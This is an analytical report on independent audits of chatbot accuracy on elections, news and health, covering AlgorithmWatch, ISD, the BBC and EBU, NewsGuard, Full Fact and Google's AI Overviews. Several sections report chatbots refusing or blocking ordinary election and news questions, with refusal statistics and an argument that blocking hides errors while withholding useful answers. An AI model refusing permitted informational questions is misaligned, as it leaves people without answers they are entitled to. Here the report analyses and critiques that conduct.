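AlgorithmWatch can fairly take credit for some of the corrected examples, because Microsoft said it had corrected them and named the report as the source. It can claim much less credit for the chatbot's general reliability, and doesn't try to. Helming's press release, *Microsoft‘s Bing Chat*, says that the follow-up found little progress. Microsoft also faced legal pressure in addition to publicity. The European Union's Digital Services Act already required the largest search engines, including Bing, to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission told the groups that it considered their findings highly relevant to that law.

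### Blocked questions and the API dispute in 2024

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict its chatbot's answers about elections. In 2024, 9to5Google reported, Gemini responded with a message that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and directed users to Google Search. Google said it restricted these answers out of "an abundance of caution" in a year with many elections.

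AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again before the September 2024 state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, this time with CASM Technology. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes 512 prompts and 107,021 answers from Gemini, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, collected over two weeks. Safeguards had improved in every model except GPT-3.5, the older of the two OpenAI models, but AlgorithmWatch still judged the chatbots unreliable. Marsh suggests that earlier investigations, including the one of Bing Chat, may have encouraged the companies to make their election pledges in early 2024. That is possible, but the many elections that year were enough reason to make them.

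Microsoft said it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems, and OpenAI did not reply. Google disputed the test, in which AlgorithmWatch had used Gemini through the API. Google said it could not reproduce the answers in the Gemini app or on the website, where voters would normally use Gemini, and that Gemini blocked election questions as intended in the company's own tests.

Meta had made the same complaint about an American test earlier that year. Experts working with the AI Democracy Projects had rated 51% of chatbot answers to voters' questions inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to VOA. Meta called the findings "meaningless" and said its Llama 2 model was for developers. It told CBS News that when it put the same prompts to its public product, Meta AI, most responses sent users to authoritative sources. The testers replied in the Las Vegas Sun that the public could use Llama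 2 through chatbot sites such as Poe and Perplexity Labs.

Both sides made a valid point. An API test shows what a model produces for businesses that build on it, and neither Google's nor Meta's reply contradicted AlgorithmWatch's results. But voters may see different answers in the developer's own app, so those results do not measure how often the Gemini app misled people in Saxony.

However, Google's defence also implies that the protection was in the app, not the model. If so, Google had stopped some voters from seeing the model's wrong answers without improving the model.

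Outside testers also have a practical reason to use the API, because apps can block automated prompts. In 2023 the two groups tested the product that voters used, and Bing's defences against automated visitors kept them from running three quarters of their prompts. If a developer blocks automated testing of its app and then dismisses API results, outsiders can only test slowly by hand. The sensible compromise is to run most prompts through the API and a smaller sample by hand in the app. A sample of a hundred would be plenty to reveal a difference as large as the one Google described, between a chatbot that answers election questions and one that blocks them.

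### The 2026 US midterms

By 2026 the companies were again letting their chatbots answer election questions. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in June that Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered them, though ordinary Google Search still showed no AI answers. Anthropic argues in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that AI models can help democracy if they answer such questions accurately and impartially. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit. Both also counted refusals on some political topics against their models when measuring political bias, which gave them a reason not to block answers. Chatbots were also refusing news questions less often.

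The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that works against extremism, tested six chatbots in mid-June. It asked each chatbot 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about registering and voting, and five were leading questions built on false or disputed claims. Analysts graded the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources, after an AI model had flagged possible faults.

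The chatbots gave complete and accurate answers to 71% of the ordinary questions in English. About 17% of the answers were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. Every chatbot except Gemini said Arizona voters had five business days to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, which was an old rule. The limit for 2026 was five calendar days.

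| Chatbot | Complete and accurate, English | Complete and accurate, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 points lower |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 14 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63–64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Each English figure rests on 150 answers. The gap between the top two and the other four is too large to be explained by chance, but the order of those four means little. Muse Spark's score is harder to compare with the others because Meta offered no similar API, so analysts had to type the prompts into the chatbot by hand.

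In Spanish, the overall share of complete and accurate answers fell to 55%. Nearly two thirds of the drop came from answers that were correct but incomplete. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail, the chatbots gave a full answer only 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English. They handled false claims about equally well in both languages, refuting 91% in English and 89% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that journalists had already debunked many of those claims, so the chatbots might do worse with newer or more local rumours.

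How testers phrase a question also affects what they find. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. The chatbots explained this in 10 of 12 answers when testers asked about it directly, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, where the same rule applied.

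The API dispute applies here too. ISD reached five of the six chatbots through an API, with web search on. In its own app, Anthropic displayed a banner on election questions that sent users to TurboVote, Democracy Works' voter information service. An API test cannot capture that banner, which would have given a misinformed voter a good place to check Sonnet's answers, though it would not have corrected them.

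Shortly before the vote, a second large study reported on seven AI products, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The project had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

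Gardner, the group's founder, concluded that AI systems that can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them". The companies had instead chosen to keep answering and give their models better data. An Anthropic spokesperson also told reporters that the company would welcome a chance to review the data behind another critical study that spring, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That study, by Forum AI, a company run by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, had reported factual errors in nearly 36% of chatbots' election answers. The request is reasonable, since a developer cannot fix an error or contest a grade without seeing the answer. ISD offers its full dataset to researchers who ask, and AlgorithmWatch published its prompts and labels in 2023.

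It is hard to credit any of these studies with changing the products. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their work with Democracy Works before ISD collected its answers. On 9 September, days after the press reported ISD's findings, Google announced that it was adding official polling places and deadlines to its AI products (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). Google used data from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, and it is unlikely to have arranged this in a few days.

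### Comparing the results

The studies' error rates vary enormously, even within 2026:

| Test | When | Questions | Answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics | August–October 2023 | Candidates, polls and voting in three European elections | 31% |
| AI Democracy Projects | 2024 | US voters' questions | 51% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections, as part of a wider news test | nearly 36% |
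| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten US states, in English | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Voting logistics in close US races | 13.9% |

At the high end, Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time.

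Bing Chat's 31% counts only answers with factual errors, while ISD's 29% also includes correct but incomplete answers, so the similar figures don't show that chatbots failed to improve over three years. ISD's 12% is the nearest equivalent to the 31%, but even that comparison doesn't establish how much chatbots improved, because naming every candidate in a Swiss canton is a different task from explaining how to register to vote in Ohio. ISD also picked states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, where outdated answers were more likely.

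Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, especially when the testers put the same questions to every chatbot in the same weeks. The June 2026 ranking of chatbots and the gap between English and Spanish both rest on such comparisons. Testing in 2023 with different questions also found worse answers in languages other than English, so the gap probably isn't specific to one test, but these figures can't show whether it has narrowed.

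States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the closest thing to a retest. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of the answers from Google's AI summaries and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. But the first round used three questions about six states, and the second used a wider set about only three of those states. ChatGPT's answers could also be accurate but unhelpful, since it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

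### Blocking as a remedy

Google's perfect score in the second round is also partly due to a change of format. Around 2 February, Google's AI began answering many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. At least 79 of the 402 responses in that round contained only nine words and some links, so they could hardly include a false statement about voting. When States United asked the AI why the format had changed, it mentioned both accuracy and making money, but a chatbot's account of its developer's motives is poor evidence.

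Suppose a chatbot answers 100 election questions and gets 30 wrong. If the developer then blocks 60 of the questions at random, about 12 of the remaining 40 answers will be wrong. Monitors who report errors as a share of all questions would see the rate fall from 30% to about 12%, while those who report errors as a share of answers given would see it stay at about 30%. Both figures are useful, because the first measures how much false information reaches voters and the second measures how far voters can trust the answers they get.

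Whether refusing to answer leaves the voter better off depends on the question and on what the chatbot offers instead. Bing Chat's refusal to recommend Telegram channels was clearly better than recommending extremist ones. A referral is the best available answer to a question about where to vote, since the chatbot doesn't know the voter's address. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers to that question, but in only 33.6% of its answers to the others. A chatbot that won't give the election date has become less useful, and the voter may go to a worse source.

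Even Google's lists of links were better than a plain refusal. Those shown to signed-out users included an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. But voters lost any guidance about which link to trust. States United objects that the written summaries had mentioned an official state election site 55.6% of the time, while the lists never did.

Blocking also made more sense in 2024 than it would have in 2026. If Gemini's app performed about as well as the version ISD tested in June 2026, blocking voting questions then would have withheld about five complete and accurate answers for every flawed one. A developer could instead block only the kinds of question its chatbot often gets wrong and attach an official link to its answers to the rest.

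In the October study, chatbots responded to 32% of voting questions in Spanish with a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The official links were also less useful to people asking in Spanish, because only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

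## Chatbot answers about the news: repeated tests by broadcasters and fact-checkers

Few of the election studies repeated their tests, so nobody can use them to track whether chatbots are getting more accurate. Three other monitoring programmes repeatedly test chatbots on the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran rounds in late 2024 and mid-2025. NewsGuard has tested the leading chatbots since July 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, started asking chatbots the same questions every day in 2026. The BBC found that chatbots had improved, while NewsGuard found that over roughly the same period they had become almost twice as likely to repeat false claims.

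### How the broadcasters grade answers

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded the answers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 100 questions about current news, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The BBC published the results in February 2025 and then worked with the EBU on a larger test.

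The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes this second round. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the same four chatbots in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and none was meant to trick the chatbot. Some broadcasters added their own questions. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the extra ones, without knowing which chatbot had written them.

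The journalists judged five things:

- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the answer
- whether the answer separated fact from opinion
- whether it put opinions into the broadcaster's mouth
- whether it gave enough context for someone new to the subject

The graders could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each criterion. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked every significant fault the graders reported. This check was better at removing false alarms than at finding faults the graders had missed.

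In 45% of the answers to the shared questions, the journalists found at least one significant fault. These are the shares for each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Any significant fault | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, since the other three together had significant faults in only 34% of their answers. All four had similar rates of accuracy faults, between 18% and 22%.

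The wording of the prompts may explain part of Gemini's sourcing score. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to a source, often the broadcaster, but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU thinks Gemini may have been reacting to the instruction, which few ordinary users would type. The instruction is a less likely explanation for the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no link to any specific article or page.

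Many of the factual errors were outdated facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope more than five weeks after his death, and Copilot did so while giving the date he died. The chatbots' overall score also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant faults in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

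### The BBC's two rounds

The fair comparison between the two rounds uses only BBC answers, where significant faults fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that 14-point drop. The EBU's 45% is not comparable with the BBC's earlier 51%, because the first round involved one broadcaster and one language.

The drop varied by type of fault and by chatbot. The share of answers with significant accuracy faults fell from 31% to 25%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Failures to separate fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%, and failures to give enough context fell from 22% to 13%. Gemini's accuracy faults fell from 46% to 25%, but its sourcing faults stayed at about 47%. ChatGPT and Perplexity became no more accurate.

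The BBC also changed its procedure between the rounds, with probably opposite effects on the results. In 2024 it used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and in 2025 the free ones, which may well be weaker. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about breaking news, which is hardest for chatbots.

Differences between newsrooms are another reason for caution. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, took part in the 2025 test in English, using the same shared questions, and found significant faults in 53% of the answers it reviewed. That was 16 points more than the BBC found in nearly the same test in the same weeks. The gap is slightly larger than the BBC's improvement over six months, though that improvement was at least measured within one newsroom. Some of the gap may come from the extra questions or the instruction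 to use each broadcaster's own reporting, but some may be because DW's journalists were stricter.

Checking a single answer in these rounds could take a journalist several hours, and the EBU says it will have to find quicker methods before it can test regularly.

### NewsGuard's false claims, 2024 to 2026

NewsGuard runs a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat particular falsehoods. For each round, its analysts pick ten claims from False Claim Fingerprints, the company's catalogue of provably false claims. They put each claim to every chatbot in neutral, leading and malicious wordings.

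In August 2025, for example, testers asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda, a Russian network of false news sites (Desmarais, 2025, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*).

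Some critics object that leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some people do use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to write propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but including them means that the overall score is not the error rate for honest questions about the news.

The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. But the August 2024 rate was unusually low. In the first round, in July 2024, 90 of 300 replies (30%) contained misinformation and 88 were non-responses, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. NewsGuard (2025) found false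 claims in 94 of 330 replies (28%) in June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20% for July.

| Round | Repeated the false claim | No response | Refuted it | False claims as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
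| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard chose to report the change from August 2024 to August 2025, when the rate of false claims nearly doubled. Measured from July 2024 to July 2025, the rate fell by a third. It rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025 alone, almost as much as over the full year to August. Since all the chatbots are tested on the same ten claims each month, a few especially convincing hoaxes make the whole industry look worse, and testing more chatbots doesn't correct for this.

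NewsGuard also changed its definition of failure. In its July 2025 monitor, it counted both false claims and non-responses in its "fail rate". Two weeks after publishing it, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average fail rate had almost doubled in a year, but counted only false claims. By the earlier definition, the fail rate had fallen from 49% to 35%. Counting false claims alone is defensible, because a user who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. But the same figures also show that chatbots refuted more falsehoods than a year earlier.

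The 2026 rounds are inconclusive. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots, within the range of earlier months. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same 11, but its public page gives no overall figure, and readers must provide their details to download the report.

### Why the BBC's results improved and NewsGuard's worsened

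The BBC's and NewsGuard's results differ less than their headlines do. The BBC measured how often answers were seriously flawed, while NewsGuard emphasised how often chatbots repeated falsehoods. The share of falsehoods that chatbots successfully debunked in NewsGuard's tests rose from 51% to 65% between the two Augusts, an improvement similar to the BBC's.

Refusals account for most of the remaining difference. The chatbots NewsGuard tested declined to answer almost a third of the prompts in August 2024. A year later they answered everything, with a net increase of 17 false claims and 14 debunks for every 100 prompts. This is consistent with the chatbots answering the questions they used to avoid and getting about half of them wrong. A drop in refusals could have had little effect on the BBC's results, because chatbots refused only about 3% of its questions in the first round and the broadcasters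 left refusals out of the graded answers anyway.

Web search also affects the two tests differently. It generally helps with a question like "Who is the Pope?", because thousands of reliable pages give the answer. But when a hoax is a few days old, the only pages about it may be the ones that spread it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots gained web access during the year NewsGuard studied, which made them more accurate on some prompts but more likely to repeat misinformation on others.

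Search can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity had searched the web since its launch and still had the worst decline, going from no false claims to 14 in 30 replies. Desmarais notes that NewsGuard offered no reason for the decline beyond pointing to users' complaints on Reddit.

Rankings also depend heavily on the task. In August 2025 Claude had the best NewsGuard score, repeating false claims in 10% of replies, against 40% for ChatGPT. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the reverse from a spring 2026 test of factual detail on news topics, with at least one verifiable error in 41% of Claude's responses and 9% of ChatGPT's. Both companies had updated their models in between, but the tests also measure different things. A chatbot can be good at recognising a Russian hoax and still get dates and vote counts wrong. Forum AI's measure also counts any error, so a long answer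 has more chances to fail than a short one.

The wording of questions matters in academic tests as well. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a study in which six chatbots were much less accurate on emerging news when the prompts were imperfect. A programme that uses well-formed questions will therefore report better results than one that builds mistakes into its prompts, as NewsGuard does with its leading questions.

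### Full Fact's daily questions

In most tests each chatbot gets a question once, so the testers can't tell a chatbot that always gets it wrong from one that does so occasionally. Full Fact designed its benchmark partly to find out. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity asks several AI models the same questions every day and judges the answers on five criteria:

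- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same from day to day and from one wording to another.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't spread misinformation.

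Full Fact published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, after ten weeks of putting questions to five AI models. The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were about simple facts, and others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

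The answers to many questions were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses were presenting old figures or policies as current and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

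Repeating a test daily is a good way to find unstable answers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random, a single test has a 10% chance of catching the error. Ten daily tests have a 65% chance, and ten weeks of daily tests will almost certainly catch it. Even occasional errors matter, because someone may ask about their right to vote on a day when the chatbot gets it wrong.

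A daily record can also help explain why an answer changed. If an answer switches from wrong to right on a particular date and stays right, testers can check whether the developer released a new model that day or whether someone published a correction. The BBC's two rounds were about six months apart, which is far too long to trace changes this way.

Still, 22 questions are a narrow base for judging a chatbot in general, and one report can't establish a trend. Full Fact publishes its questions and its own reference answers, so later rounds will need some new questions in case developers correct only the answers to the published ones.

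### What developers changed

There is little evidence that any of these programmes led a developer to make general improvements to a chatbot, and the broadcasters don't claim that they did. In its 2025 report, published eight months after the BBC's first findings, the EBU complained that developers had "not prioritized this issue".

The improvement the BBC found also fits ordinary product updates at least as well as outside pressure. Google replaced the model behind Gemini between the rounds, and Gemini's accuracy improved most. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve. If the BBC's criticism had been the main cause, Gemini's sourcing would have been an obvious thing to fix, yet it stayed as bad as before. The BBC also had no unnamed company for comparison, because its first report had named all four.

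NewsGuard's record offers a rough test of whether naming companies matters. For the first year, it published only combined scores, arguing that "naming and shaming" one company distracts from weaknesses they all share. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered named results only to people who worked at AI companies. NewsGuard first published the names on 4 September 2025. Inflection's Pi had the highest rate of bad replies, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Gemini had the second lowest, at 17%, up from 7% a year earlier. With 30 prompts per chatbot, that is a rise from two bad replies to five.

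NewsGuard published all the names together, an approach that Raji and Buolamwini credited with much of the Gender Shades audit's effect. Even so, Axios reported that none of the ten companies answered NewsGuard's request for comment. The overall rate then fell from 35% in August 2025 to just over 28% in January 2026, but it had fallen by more between June and July 2025, while the scores were still anonymous. There is no sign that publishing the names made a difference, though the rate varies so much that an effect of a few points would not be visible.

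Developers responded most clearly after a separate test in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false narratives that NewsGuard had traced to Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Testers asked about each narrative in both a neutral and a leading way. The six most popular American chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse, and Bing's failed more often than they succeeded.

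After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary. The change was probably a response to the test, but it looks like a narrow fix. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. It also disputed the method, arguing that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and that such queries are rare. Neither NPR nor NewsGuard has reported a retest with new questions.

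NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it challenged the false premise at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as reporting by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Five paragraphs later, it added that it could find no official confirmation. Google is right that a caveat has some value, but readers who stop after the first paragraph won't see one placed that late.

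### Corrections that bypass the developer

Fact-checkers can also change a chatbot's answers simply by publishing an article it can find. Full Fact tested this from February 2026, before starting its benchmark. Its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards.

Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months, but it didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model said that a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real. All three gave correct answers after the fact check appeared. Grok also corrected its answer about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model corrected its false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited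 Full Fact's articles in their corrected answers.

Those citations are good evidence that the articles caused the changes, better than anything in the BBC's or NewsGuard's series. The effect was unreliable, though. Two Gemini models kept labeling a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then produced the false claim that he was not mayor.

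Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested through the API, a complaint Google also made about AlgorithmWatch's election test. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures, which would put any chatbot at a disadvantage. Google also said that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show what a Gemini user would have seen while the claims were new.

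This kind of correction is narrow, since each article deals with one claim, and late, because a falsehood often spreads fastest in the hours before anyone has checked it. But it may last. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers on the same subject once they are in its training data.

### The monitors' commercial interests

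Chatbots can only use fact checks and news reports they can access, and publishers increasingly want payment for that access. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, many publishers suspect AI companies of having trained models on their work and fear losing readers to chatbots. Some have signed licensing deals and others have sued.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results of their own tests. The EBU is negotiating with technology companies on its members' behalf, and a high error rate strengthens its position. Alongside its error rates, it asks for more control over how chatbots use its members' work, for prominent links to the originals, and for regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content. The graders did not see the chatbots' names, which kept them from favouring one company over another, but they could still have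 graded all four too harshly.

Publishers can also affect the answers they grade. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages, and the EBU accepts that the lawsuit may be the reason. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites. They lifted the blocks only for the test, so everyday answers may draw on less public-service journalism than the graded ones. A developer could fairly reply that publishers who withhold good information share some responsibility for bad answers. The EBU says that AI companies should get permission before using publishers' content, and that it already works closely with many of them.

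NewsGuard has a more direct interest in the results because it sells AI companies custom testing and licences to its catalogue of false claims. A poor industry score is therefore also an advertisement for its services. The monthly tests draw on the same catalogue, so a chatbot whose developer had bought a licence would probably score better even if it had become no better at spotting falsehoods outside it.

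NewsGuard has also competed with the chatbots it grades since 23 June 2026, when it launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, 15 days after publishing its May monitor (NewsGuard, 2026). The chatbot answers only from news sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, and Stelter reports for CNN that the company splits the revenue evenly with the publishers whose work it uses. On its product page, NewsGuard tells customers that leading chatbots repeat false claims "on average 35% of the time". That was the rate in August 2025, but by the launch NewsGuard had the more recent figure of 28% from January.

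NewsGuard responds to doubts about its method by saying that it gives researchers prompts and examples on request, and that an audit repeated weeks later will naturally produce different results because both the chatbots and the available information have changed. Both points are fair, but they don't address the conflict of interest. The company can't resolve that by grading its own chatbot, because the chatbot consults the catalogue that supplies the test questions. Someone else would have to run the test with different questions.

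Full Fact has a smaller commercial interest, but it too has an interest in the conclusion that chatbots "cannot replace the role of fact checkers". It listed each error from its trial, so readers can judge how serious each one was.

Monitors have still published favorable results about chatbots. NPR had taken part in the EBU study, and NewsGuard had launched a rival product only weeks before the two ran their July 2026 test, so both had reasons to want a bad result. But NPR reported that the chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

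## Google's AI health summaries and the Guardian's investigation

AI Overviews are short answers that Google's Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results. Gemini retrieves relevant web pages, writes a summary and usually links to some of the pages. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 it had more than two billion monthly users in over 200 countries. People who look up a symptom see an overview even if they did not ask for one.

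In early January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of these summaries. Its reporters ran a range of health searches and sent the results to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* lists several of the faults. One overview listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it actually screens for cervical cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice".

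Another overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect", because many patients need such foods to keep their weight up and may otherwise be too frail for treatment. Google replied that the right diet depends on the patient, and that the overview discussed different types of fat and cited reputable sources such as Johns Hopkins University. But if the right diet depends on the patient, an overview shouldn't advise patients in general to avoid high-fat foods.

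### The liver blood test answer

The best-known example came from the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The overview listed the component tests in bold with many numbers and little context, and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

British health charities had examined the same search in the Patient Information Forum's May 2025 report, *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. In it, the British Liver Trust said the overview's figures were accurate only for adult men. Three of the overview's references were American and one was Indian, and the trust warned that the figures could differ from what British doctors consider normal by up to a factor of ten.

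Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overview gives 40 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme when the correct limit for women is 30. A woman whose result is 36 would think it normal and might skip her follow-up appointment. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until its late stages, so she may have no other warning.

Better numbers would solve her problem, but they wouldn't help a patient with serious liver disease whose results really are in the normal range. The overview didn't mention that this can happen. A healthy person could also wrongly conclude that they are ill, since the trust says about 20% of people with results outside the range have a perfectly healthy liver.

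### Google's reply and the two removals

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the "vast majority" of overviews were "factual and helpful". It also said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts it has long shown above its search results.

On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that overviews no longer appeared for two searches, the one about liver blood tests and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced them. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that Google declined to discuss individual removals. The company said its own clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", which implies that in some instances it was inaccurate.

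TechCrunch tried several of the searches hours later and got no overviews, though Google still offered to answer in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* in Becker's Hospital Review. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that the original two searches showed extracts from ordinary web pages instead of overviews two days after the Guardian's report.

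Google may have corrected the vaginal cancer answer rather than removed it. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* reports that the search still produced an overview, but that it now described the pap test correctly. This is weaker evidence of a fix, because the Guardian had found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times.

### Detecting a narrow fix

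Google removed the liver summaries only for searches that used the reported wording, so people who asked the same thing differently could still get one. This was a sensible stopgap because it kept a disputed answer from readers while Google reviewed it, but patients cannot tell which wording is safe.

A tester can detect a narrow fix by running three groups of searches: the reported wording, rewordings of the same question, and similar questions that no one has reported. For the liver case, the third group might include searches for the normal range for kidney or thyroid tests.

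| Reported wording | Rewordings | Similar questions | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | Old fault remains | Old fault remains | Block on particular searches |
| No summary | No summary | Old fault remains | Block on the topic |
| Corrected | Corrected | Old fault remains | Correction for the topic |
| Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | General improvement |

The Guardian's first check, though limited, matches the top row. If TechCrunch's searches included the reworded queries, Google had widened the block within hours. That could still have been a narrow fix, because the Guardian had just published those rewordings.

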